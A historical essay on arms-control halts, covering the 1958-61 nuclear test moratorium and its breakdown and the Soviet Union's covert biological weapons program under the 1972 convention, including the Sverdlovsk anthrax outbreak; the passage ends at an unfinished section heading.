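From the tremors of American underground tests in the autumn of 1958, American scientists concluded early in 1959 that the proposed network could reliably tell bombs from earthquakes only above about 20 kilotons, compared with the Hiroshima bomb's yield of 15. The physicist Albert Latter then argued that a bomb set off in a large enough underground cavity would shake the ground far less than one packed tightly in rock. The Soviet delegates did not welcome the new figures, and discussing them widened the disagreement at Geneva. Burr and Montford note that the revision was mistaken, and that the original experts had understated the difficulty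 far less than the Americans believed.

The United States wanted inspections to resolve the uncertainty. In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of 20 visits a year, enough to check one in five of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about a hundred such tremors annually. The Soviet Union would usually accept three. Eisenhower also hoped inspectors would help open up Soviet society. Khrushchev regarded them as spies and wrote in his memoirs that they would have found the Soviet Union "in a relatively weak position".

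In the spring of 1960 the two sides nearly reached a compromise in which a treaty would ban all tests except small underground ones, and a further moratorium would cover those. The leaders were to meet in Paris in May to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. But on 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the chance of a compromise was lost. The halt continued with little prospect of the treaty it was supposed to lead to.

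The Americans also could not confirm that the Soviets were observing the moratorium. In July 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky reported to President John F. Kennedy that it did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested since November 1958. According to the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, some Soviet activity looked suspicious but had equally plausible explanations that did not involve testing. The Soviets could have fired small shots underground without giving American intelligence any evidence of them.

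The Soviet Union probably did not test in secret during the halt. Russia's official list of Soviet tests, published in 1996, shows none in 1959 or 1960. *Tsar-Bomb Is 50* (Veselovsky, 2011), a memoir by the former head of a testing department at a Soviet weapons laboratory, also records none. The Americans had worried for three years about hidden tests of a few kilotons, but the Soviet Union ended the halt with explosions too large to go undetected.

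### The experiments at Los Alamos

In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume nuclear testing and added that its weapons research would continue, including "laboratory-type experiments". Few people outside the government can have known what this covered. Two weeks later the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico began a series of hydronuclear experiments, which stop far short of a nuclear explosion and release almost no nuclear energy.

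Their purpose was safety. Nuclear weapons contain conventional high explosive, which a plane crash could set off, and designers want to be sure that no nuclear explosion would follow. According to Thorn and Westervelt's Los Alamos report *Hydronuclear Experiments* (1987), the last American series before the halt had dealt almost entirely with this problem and had given puzzling results. With no tests to run, the designers had time to go back over the data. In June 1959 two of them warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be safe in an accident. The warning cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service the year before. The military restricted how crews handled them, and production of some stopped.

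The usual remedy was to redesign the weapons and test them, but the halt ruled out testing. Los Alamos proposed the much smaller experiments instead. Its director, Norris Bradbury, wanted an assurance that the president understood what he was approving. At the end of December, Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that none would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Officials ruled that they were not nuclear weapon tests under the terms of the halt. They did not announce the experiments, but kept an announcement ready in case they needed it.

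Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments between January 1960 and the summer of 1961, underground at a remote site. The Livermore laboratory did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest Los Alamos experiment released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of TNT, about one 80-millionth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory knew of the program until 1976, when Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned it in a memoir.

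It is hard to call the experiments a violation, because nobody had defined a nuclear test. It is easier to call them circumvention, since they helped a few designers and instrument specialists stay in practice, and the laboratory used some of them to improve its data on bomb materials. But if they were circumvention, it was very mild, because Thorn and Westervelt say they could contribute essentially nothing to the design of new weapons, which, apart from fallout, was the main thing the halt was meant to prevent. The secrecy is harder to defend. Had the Soviets found out, they would have had only an American assurance that the explosions were tiny, and the Americans were refusing to accept similar assurances from them.

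Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a test halt. They worked for a laboratory with an interest in testing, but the episode partly supports their conclusion. For one important weapon, Los Alamos happened to have a safer version that it had fully tested before the halt, and the military could refit its stockpile. In 1966 an American bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the high explosive in its bombs went off without a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been over a thousand times more likely without the refit. Another weapon had no tested alternative, and the military had to wait for it until after testing resumed. However, the faults predated the halt, and the designers discovered them partly because the halt gave them time to look.

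### How the Americans lost their readiness

The rest of the American test organisation declined quickly. According to Foster's foreword, the United States dismantled most of the infrastructure it had used for tests in Nevada and the Pacific. At Los Alamos, much of the testing staff had moved to other work within a year. Ogle's history also describes how the military task force that had run the Pacific tests weakened in early 1959 and ended in 1961.

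The 1958 working group had predicted roughly this for a halt that people believed would be permanent, even though the American government had publicly said it was free to resume. In June 1961 the White House asked for a paper on resuming tests. Yet the Atomic Energy Commission hardly discussed the subject at its meetings that summer, according to notes in the ICAAD collection. Other notes in the collection show how low a priority it was. In July and August staff listed the electrical cable that new tests would require, but apparently nobody told them to act on the lists. A message asking for specifications and immediate purchase went out in early September, after the Soviets had resumed testing.

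### The decision in Moscow

On 5 July 1961 Khrushchev told the visiting Chinese deputy premier, Chen Yi, that the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, had already decided to resume testing. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (1961), a translation of the Soviet minutes, shows that he did not yet know when the scientists would be ready, but expected them to need six weeks to two months. He planned to announce the tests beforehand and blame them on "the imperialists". He expected an outcry but thought the tests were worth it because they would put pressure on the West over Germany.

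He meant the crisis over Berlin. The city lay inside communist East Germany, but American, British and French troops still occupied its western half. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a peace treaty with East Germany that would end their occupation rights. He had made his public promise at the Moscow rally only two weeks earlier.

On 10 July Khrushchev called the weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them to prepare for tests in the autumn. Sakharov, who had led much of the work on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, passed Khrushchev a note arguing that new tests would help the United States improve its weapons and would do lasting harm to the negotiations and to disarmament. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he also thought the Soviet Union would learn little technically, and he was the only person there to object openly. Over dinner Khrushchev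 lectured him for half an hour or more, saying that the Soviet Union had to negotiate from strength and must not test less than the Americans. Khrushchev said he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

Sakharov obeyed and led the work on the largest bomb of the series. His team designed it in under four months. According to Wellerstein, they reused a bomb casing left over from an abandoned 1956 project, and Sakharov was still changing the design days before the test. So the most notorious Soviet test did not result from years of secret preparation during the halt.

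Other work started earlier. Veselovsky recalls that the theorists at his laboratory received their assignments for new designs before the government decree of July. American analysts, writing on 7 September in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), thought that the Soviets had been preparing their test sites "for many months" in case they decided to resume. The analysts guessed that the decision came in late July, at least three weeks after it was actually made. Most likely, the laboratories kept designing throughout the halt, the military prepared the sites as a contingency, and the Presidium then decided to resume in early July or shortly before.

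Kennedy later complained that the Soviets had prepared to test while they were negotiating at Geneva. "If they fooled us once, it is their fault," he said, and a second time would be America's fault. He was right about the preparations. Soviet diplomats discussed a ban for at least eight weeks after their government had decided to resume testing, and Stelle thought this explained why they had been obstructive all year. But the Soviets had never promised not to prepare, and American officials were also reviewing whether to resume.

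The Panofsky panel had told Kennedy in July that the Soviets probably had a strong technical incentive to test. In March the physicist James Fisk had told the government's disarmament adviser, in *Letter from Fisk to McCloy*, that intelligence had in the past given warning of where and when the Soviets were preparing to test. But a site prepared as a contingency looks much like one prepared for a test already ordered. American intelligence learned of the TASS announcement only shortly before the broadcast, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Early in 1962 Time's *The Atom* column reported that Kennedy would now demand inspections for test preparations as well as for tests.

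### The size of the Soviet series

Accounts of the Soviet series give very different totals.

| Number of tests | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| 31 | Popular histories, probably following early American announcements |
| 45 | Foster's foreword to Ogle's history, for the 65 days from 1 September |
| More than 50 | Time, early 1962 |
| 59 | Russia's official list, for the whole of 1961 |

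The lowest figure is wrong. American scientists numbered each Soviet explosion, and their report on the 1961 series discusses shots 80 to 116, which makes at least 37 if the numbering had no gaps. The higher totals differ mainly because the United States did not announce every test it detected and probably missed some of the smallest. *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985* (Sands, Norris and Cochran, 1986) lists some that Washington never made public. Russia's list is the most complete.

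Even by Foster's count, the Soviets averaged two explosions every three days. Fourteen exceeded a megaton. The largest, on 30 October, yielded 50 megatons by the usual Russian figure and 58 or 63 by American estimates. Sakharov had designed it for 100 megatons but replaced some of its uranium with lead to reduce the fallout.

The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the Soviet Union's resumption, but waited almost eight months to resume atmospheric ones. On 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests, which he rejected on the 9th. By then Kennedy had ordered underground tests, and the first took place in Nevada in the middle of the month. These were small, and the White House worried that they would look weak beside the Soviet ones. Atmospheric tests began in April 1962. That series included more than 30 explosions in the Pacific, with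 a combined yield of about 40 megatons, less than that of the largest Soviet bomb alone.

Loss of readiness explains only part of the eight months. Ogle's history shows how much the United States had to rebuild, including the task force, the aircraft for sampling radioactive clouds and a base at Christmas Island, which Britain controlled. Foster calls the experience "technically agonizing". But Kennedy also hesitated for months, partly because of world opinion. The Panofsky panel had given him room to wait by finding in July that none of the tests under discussion was so urgent that a reasonable delay would matter.

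### Khrushchev's reasons

Khrushchev defended the tests to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in Moscow on 6 and 7 September. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961), he said the West had answered his proposal for a German peace treaty with threats of war, and he had no choice but to show strength. Nehru replied that people had believed nuclear tests were over, and that Khrushchev himself had done much to make them believe it.

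The next day Khrushchev gave a longer list of reasons, recorded in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). He said that France had kept testing and the world had not protested, and that the inspections the Americans wanted were espionage. He argued that a test ban would lull the public while both sides went on making bombs, and that the Soviet Union had carried out fewer tests than its opponents and was entitled to catch up.

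Khrushchev was probably sincere about some of this. He had told Chen Yi in private that a test ban would mean letting Western monitoring posts into the country to gather intelligence, and his memoirs express the same fear. He was also right that the Soviet Union had tested less, though he exaggerated slightly in claiming that its total was below a third of the West's. The French tests look more like an excuse, because he did not mention them when he explained the decision to Chen Yi, though he had good reason to be frank with an ally who approved of it.

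Khrushchev was not frank with Nehru about the tests. On 7 September he told him that the largest bomb in the series would be 20 megatons, although Sakharov's team had been working on a much larger one since July.

In his memoirs Khrushchev said that scientists and the military had pressed him to resume. American analysts also saw a growing military demand for tests, above all for a defence against missiles, and they thought that the confrontation over Berlin had determined the timing. The conversation with Chen Yi supports their view on Berlin. Khrushchev made the decision during a political crisis, before he knew when his scientists could be ready, which suggests that he did not simply wait to resume until Soviet preparations were complete.

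### A broken promise, and what it gained

When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, it broke a promise but not a treaty. It had promised not to test unless the Western powers did, and the United States and Britain had not tested since 1958. The best defence is that the promise covered all the Western powers, so French tests had released Moscow from it. But the Soviet government had kept the halt through four French tests and then warned that it would resume if there were more, and France held no more before the Soviet Union resumed. The Soviet government also argued that the Americans were about to start underground tests, but Kennedy had not yet decided to do so. The United States did not break its own promise, which by then was only to give notice before testing.

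The Soviets' gains are harder to establish. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, chaired the panel that analysed debris and other data from the explosions. The State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group* contains the uncensored parts of the panel's findings from January 1962. Twelve of the tests had yields between 1.5 and 5 megatons, and the panel believed these had given the Soviets very solid knowledge of thermonuclear weapons. The Soviets had also acquired a variety of more efficient small fission weapons. But three of the shots appeared to be trials of devices from 1958, at least two others were "modest but significant" improvements on that year's designs, and the Soviets still needed more tests to match the lightest American warheads.

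Parts of a draft in the ICAAD collection rate Soviet designs more highly, placing those in some weight classes equal to the best the United States could do based on its 1958 tests. They also mention a couple of devices that American experts could not explain. One reader of the findings, apparently the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who helped invent the American hydrogen bomb, concluded that the Soviets had "certainly closed the gap" in weapon design. He worried more about what the Soviets had learned from explosions at different altitudes.

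Time's *The Atom* gave the public an alarming version, reporting that the Soviets had made giant strides and that the United States risked being overtaken unless it moved fast. Bethe did not draw that conclusion. In a speech that same January, he said that people had grossly exaggerated the value of nuclear tests because "there is very little to learn", according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Value Of A-Tests Much Exaggerated*. He was arguing against a return to American testing, but he also knew the classified evidence better than almost anyone. Giant Soviet strides are compatible with his claim that there was little to learn if the Soviets were mostly learning things that the Americans already knew.

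A government committee took a similar view of the next round of Soviet tests, in 1962. The State Department's *Addendum to December 20, 1962, Report of the NSAM 205 Committee* found that Soviet progress in small fission weapons did "not significantly alter" the country's military capabilities. That finding does not cover the large thermonuclear warheads that had impressed Bethe's panel most.

The Soviets therefore gained ground in 1961, but not necessarily because the Americans had stopped testing in 1958, since the Soviet laboratories had stopped too. In July 1961, before anyone resumed testing, the Panofsky panel expected the United States to keep some superiority for some time if neither country tested. If both tested, the panel expected that they would probably reach about the same level fairly soon. It concluded that the Soviet Union could overtake the United States in as little as three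 or four years, but only if it tested extensively in secret while the Americans did not test.

On that reasoning, the three-year halt protected the American lead. Without it, both countries would have kept testing after 1958, and the Soviets would probably have caught up earlier. Sakharov had warned Khrushchev that resuming tests would help the Americans improve their weapons. But the side that was behind had more to learn from testing, so Khrushchev had the stronger argument on the narrow technical question.

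The panel's forecast could be wrong. It relied on estimates of Soviet weapons made without a recent Soviet test to examine, and the panel included people on both sides of the argument about testing, who may have compromised on the wording. The American laboratories would also have made advances with three years of testing, perhaps in directions nobody had yet thought of. The panel itself thought surprises were likely in small battlefield weapons. But if the halt had held back only the Americans, one would expect the Soviets to have drawn ahead overall, and nothing in the 1961 results suggests that they had.

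The case that the Soviet Union exploited the halt is stronger for the months after 1 September 1961. For almost eight months the Soviet Union had data from a full series of atmospheric tests, while the United States had only small underground ones. The United States could have closed that gap sooner if it had been better prepared and Kennedy had wanted to. Resuming first brought a real but short advantage, which came too late to help Khrushchev in Berlin. American analysts had judged in September that new designs could not become operational weapons within the next few months, and the Western garrisons stayed in the city.

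Staying ready to test would have been a fairly cheap precaution for the United States. It would not have stopped the Soviets from testing, but it would have reduced what they could gain by resuming first and by surprise. When the United States accepted the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, it also committed to staying ready to resume them.

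## Running a secret program behind a ban: Soviet biological weapons after 1972

From 1975 until it dissolved in December 1991, the Soviet Union violated a treaty banning biological weapons by secretly running the largest biological weapons program in history. Khrushchev had announced his nuclear tests before they began, and he could hardly have hidden a 50-megaton explosion. Biological weapons are far easier to hide because most of the work goes on indoors, in buildings that look like vaccine plants.

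### Nixon's renunciation

The United States had begun its own program during the Second World War. President Richard Nixon ended it on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required him to and without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He said in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might start global epidemics. Research would continue only on defensive measures such as immunization. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, poisons that living things produce. He kept the country's chemical weapons, though the country stopped making new ones.

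Nixon was also giving up weapons his government did not greatly value. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that American officials had concluded the weapons "lacked military usefulness". *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says the American program had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. Both can be true, since a weapon may work and still add little to an arsenal of thousands of nuclear warheads.

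He said the halt would not leave the country open to surprise by an enemy that ignored "these rational restraints", because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programs. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 in front of American and foreign reporters, and turned army laboratories over to cancer research.

### A ban without inspectors

Diplomats had usually dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. In July 1969 Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union objected that this might intensify the chemical arms race. It dropped the objection on 30 March 1971, and American and Soviet negotiators wrote the final text. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975.

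The *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (U.S. Department of State) forbids parties to develop, make or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that protective or other peaceful work could not justify. It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering them, and gave parties nine months to destroy whatever they had.

Whether the convention allows a laboratory to keep a biological agent depends on the purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the convention does not state how much anthrax is too much for vaccine work. A factory built to make weapons violates the convention but may look just like a lawful one.

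The British draft of the convention would have banned research for weapons and provided for on-site inspection. The Americans and Soviets removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). A party that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention in December 1971, partly because it thought the controls inadequate.

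A party can withdraw from the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The Soviet Union could therefore have left openly, as Japan left the naval treaties, but it remained a party and hid its weapons program.

### Which came first

The Soviet program began in 1928, so neither Nixon nor the convention created it. By the late 1960s it was doing badly. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, recalled that the military had considered closing it. Many generals believed that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons redundant. Soviet biology was also weak, because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and had banned its teaching until 1964.

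The Soviet leadership decided to rebuild the program around genetic engineering. Zilinskas dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg dates its approval by the Communist Party's Central Committee to the end of 1971. They wrote the main history of the program together, largely from interviews with people who had worked in its civilian half, so they are not independent sources. The decrees themselves are still secret.

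| Date | Soviet program | Renunciation and treaty |
|---|---|---|
| August 1967 | Secret decree orders preparations for chemical and biological warfare | |
| November 1969 | | Nixon renounces biological weapons |
| 1970 or early 1971 | Biologists propose a program based on genetic engineering | Soviet Union still opposes a separate biological treaty |
| March 1971 | | Soviet Union accepts a separate treaty |
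| During 1971 | Secret decree orders the creation of Biopreparat; leadership approves a huge expansion | General Assembly endorses the convention in December |
| April 1972 | | Convention opens for signature |
| 1973 | First of three joint party and government decrees directing the work | |
| March 1975 | Work continues | Convention enters into force |

The convention did not cause the expansion, because the Soviet leadership approved the expansion before signing the convention. Nixon's halt is harder to rule out as a cause. Soviet interest predated the halt, since the 1967 decree came two years earlier and responded to an American program that was then active. But the much larger commitment came within about two years of Nixon's announcement. The dates don't show whether the leadership saw the halt as an opening or would have expanded the program anyway.

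The Soviet government took up the treaty banning biological weapons and the expansion of its own biological weapons program in the same year, so it is unlikely that it signed sincerely and decided to cheat later.

The Soviet Union began violating the treaty only in March 1975, when the treaty became binding on it. Until then, it was acting in bad faith. When it ratified the treaty, it told the other parties that it had no biological weapons and so had nothing to destroy.

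### Biopreparat and its cover stories

Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization that developed drugs and vaccines, reported to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff, which ran the biological weapons program. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, so a few dozen more institutes and plants did not look unusual. Perhaps 15 percent of their work was civilian, which gave local people an explanation for the facilities.

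The older military side of the program had three main institutes, at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Ministry of Agriculture worked on diseases of livestock and crops. The Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences contributed research.

Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, not including the island. By other counts, Biopreparat alone had about 45, which would put the total above 50. The counts probably differ partly because of reserve plants. At least seven or eight factories existed mainly to switch to weapons production if the leadership expected a major war, and Leitenberg estimates that together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year of an order.

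The staff figures are even rougher. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director until he defected, gave the most quoted estimate of more than 60,000 people, roughly half in Biopreparat. Totals like this include guards, drivers and people doing legitimate vaccine work, so they are a poor guide to how many people knowingly worked on weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had the clearance to know its real purpose. The Ministry of Defense has never published a budget, and dollar estimates are largely guesswork because the Soviet rouble had no market exchange rate.

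Employees were told different things depending on their rank. The first cover story, or "legend", was that the institute did civilian research. People who needed to know more were told a second one, that the institute was developing defenses against foreign germ weapons. Only the small group with the highest clearance was officially told that the work was offensive, although Domaradskij thought that anyone working there could have guessed.

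Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the Americans were cheating. Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them the treaty existed. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that it had entered into force but did not print the articles that said what it banned.

Even the Soviet General Staff knew little about the biological weapons program. Zilinskas describes long interviews between 1990 and 1993 in which former Soviet planners talked frankly about nuclear war and strategy. The two published volumes of these interviews do not contain the word "biological". He thinks only a few officers knew in 1971 that an expansion of the program was under discussion.

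### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 68 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. Anthrax is mainly a disease of livestock, but people can catch it by eating infected meat or inhaling spores. Governments and scientists argued for the next thirteen years about which had caused the deaths.

News reached the West through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with contacts among Soviet émigrés. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) follows the story through declassified American documents. The newspaper's first report, in October 1979, mentioned a germ accident and thousands of deaths but gave no details. The CIA had heard similar rumours from an émigré but thought the evidence insufficient. In early 1980 the newspaper added that an explosion at a secret military installation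 had released anthrax and killed about a thousand people.

The reports gave American analysts a place and a month, although there had been no explosion and the reported death toll was far too high. The analysts went back over satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military base called Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the Soviet defense minister.

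In March 1980 American intelligence agencies saw a "high probability" that the base still had an active weapons program, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980). They reasoned that so many victims implied a release larger than any defensive laboratory should have been able to produce. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved, but did not think the evidence proved current production. This mattered legally, because old stocks would have pointed to a failure to destroy existing weapons rather than to the production of new ones.

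TASS answered that month that people had eaten contaminated meat. The story was somewhat plausible, since anthrax occurred naturally in the region and veterinarians had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long argued for a ban on biological weapons, to review its evidence. He was not convinced. Most of the sources were repeating what Soviet doctors had told them, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. CIA analysts thought that deaths spread over nearly two months required two causes, first airborne spores and then meat from contaminated cattle, but Meselson saw no evidence of the intestinal form of the disease that bad meat would cause.

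He was right about that detail, but his conclusion was wrong. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling spores, so an airborne release could explain all the deaths without contaminated meat. In the meantime, the Soviet account gained support. Soviet scientists presented it at meetings in the United States in April 1988, and Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what science knew about anthrax. He told the Senate much the same in 1989.

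No one could check the American accusations until the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush that the accusations were true. Meselson then took a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. Autopsy samples showed the chest damage that inhaled anthrax causes. The team also mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military base, that livestock had died farther along the same line, and that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

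People from the program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax plant.

Even the map did not show what the anthrax was for. Meselson estimated a release small enough to have come from defensive research, while American weapons experts thought it must have been far larger. Alibek said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. His testimony is more persuasive than either estimate, since the Soviet government opened a replacement plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Yeltsin said that the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had asked the defense minister to scrap the Sverdlovsk plant, and that the military had moved it instead.

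### Why suspicion did not become proof

American agencies identified the right site within a year of the accident, but they could not convince sceptical scientists for more than a decade. The lack of inspections only partly explains why.

Satellites could photograph trucks and fences but could not show what a fermentation tank was for. The treaty allowed defensive research with the same germs, so an accident with anthrax did not prove a violation. The Soviets held the evidence that could have settled the question, such as autopsy samples and information about where victims had worked, in a closed city. Some of it would have been quite easy to interpret, given that Meselson's team needed only two visits.

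The United States had also damaged its own credibility. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a fungal toxin known as "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, found the charge unsubstantiated. Much of the case on Sverdlovsk came from the same agencies, so scientists had some reason to discount that case. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the administration's claims about the wider Soviet program understated it, though many people at the time thought the claims were exaggerated.

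Diplomacy did not produce evidence either. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested about Sverdlovsk six or seven times, and Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty or détente, the easing of relations between the superpowers. The convention obliged the parties to consult, but the Soviet Union could meet that obligation by repeating its claim that bad meat had caused the outbreak.

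### Two defectors and a promise of access

Proof of the program came from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, while Zilinskas puts it in March. British and American officials questioned him for months, and in the spring of 1990 the two governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the program. They kept the protest private, partly to avoid weakening the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

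Gorbachev denied that the program existed, though Western leaders and diplomats raised it with his government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. According to Leitenberg, documents from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, show that he knew about the program all along. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes records of the leadership debating how to keep up the cover story. Alibek recalled that when he delivered the written Soviet reply to a deputy foreign minister, the deputy minister told him he knew none of it was true.

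The same documents show that the Politburo had been discussing the program since November 1986, three years before Pasechnik left. Soviet officials expected the chemical weapons treaty then under negotiation to bring foreign inspectors into the country, so they planned to destroy the biological stockpiles before the inspectors came, while keeping the research and the factories. The military delayed, and destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Still, the prospect of inspections under a different treaty had pushed the leadership to do more than years of accusations had, although its aim was to conceal the program better.

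After American pressure, Yeltsin admitted in early 1992 that the program had existed, and in April he issued a decree committing Russia to the convention. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it but did not. Alibek defected that autumn and described the program's full extent. In September 1992, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised access to its military biological sites.

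Visits to other facilities went ahead, but the military sites stayed closed. Russian negotiators insisted on first agreeing on definitions and rules for visits. They also wanted access to American military medical laboratories, including some overseas, because the agreement promised reciprocity. The talks had stopped by 1996, and Leitenberg thinks the Russians deliberately made them fail. The three main military institutes were still closed to foreigners when Zilinskas wrote in 2016, and Russian officials were again saying that the Soviet program was purely defensive.

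American and European aid did more than the Trilateral Statement to open former Biopreparat and agricultural sites to foreigners, and it paid to convert those sites to civilian work. Biopreparat's directors needed the money, but the Ministry of Defense was able to refuse it.

### Why the Soviet Union did it

Writers have offered several explanations for the decision of 1971, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

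#### Lobbying by biologists

The best evidence concerns Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who rose quickly in both the Academy of Sciences and the party. By the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo. Western biologists were learning to cut and join DNA, a technique whose risks they would later discuss with Soviet scientists at Asilomar. Soviet laboratories were falling further behind, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to help them catch up.

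Ovchinnikov reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though the quotation may be apocryphal. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971, modeled on a physicist's letter to Stalin about the atomic bomb, that urged it to apply the new biology to weapons. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum himself but had learned its contents from friends in the Academy.

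Nearly all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the decision. A later director of his institute publicly praised him for persuading the country's leaders to fund work on "biosecurity". Ovchinnikov also had a powerful ally, General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the old program since the 1950s and needed a reason for it to survive.

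The civilian results fit this account. In 1974 the government issued a public decree to promote biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the biologists the support they had wanted. But lobbying explains who proposed the program better than it explains why the General Staff agreed to it or why the government signed a treaty banning it. The interviewees also lacked the clearance to know what happened among the top leadership.

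#### Disbelief that the Americans had stopped

Many people in the program believed, or were at least regularly told, that the United States was still making biological weapons. All the former scientists from secret laboratories whom the two historians interviewed had attended KGB briefings that made this claim, though some found the briefings crude. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured the former American facilities as they changed over to cancer research and complained that the visit was superficial.

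*Mysteries of the Soviet biological weapons program* (2012), a post on a history blog, suggests that the Soviets assumed the Americans were cheating because that is what they themselves would have done. This is plausible for many officers. Zilinskas points to a 1970 article in a US Army journal about hypothetical biological weapons. In the Soviet Union such an article would have signalled official approval, so Soviet readers may have overestimated its importance. He also cites a 1977 article by two retired Soviet generals about American research, but it appeared six years too late to have influenced the decision.

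It is much less clear that the leaders were deceived. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American program was over, though they may not have passed this on. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence looked for a secret American program for two decades and never found one. Sincere fear of such a program might explain the decision in 1971, but it became a weaker excuse with each year that the search found nothing.

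#### American deception

The United States also gave the Soviets false reasons to disbelieve it. From about 1965, the FBI and the army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. In one part of the operation, described by the journalist David Wise, a double agent passed false documents about nerve gas to Soviet intelligence. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) described another channel, Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans. After November 1969, the message was that the United States had kept a secret offensive program despite Nixon's announcement.

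The lie was especially dangerous at that moment. The officials running the operation had not told the rest of the government. The CIA and the National Security Council found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year. Nobody seems to know whether the Soviets ever received a correction.

The messages could have influenced the Soviet decision, since they continued through the months when the leadership was making it. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported the suggestion that false stories may have helped fuel the Soviet program. Leitenberg, however, concluded from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the messages did not affect the decision. None of the available Central Committee papers mentions them.

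Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they leave out reveals little about 1971. The interviews are better evidence, but few of the people who made the decision were alive to take part. For now the deception looks like a possible contributing cause, but nobody has shown that it mattered. If Smirnov used it, it would have helped him win an argument with doubtful generals. Garthoff also found the reference to the 1967 decree in an index of files that are still closed. That decree shows that Soviet leaders were worried about American germ weapons before anyone told them that Nixon was lying.

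#### Opportunity

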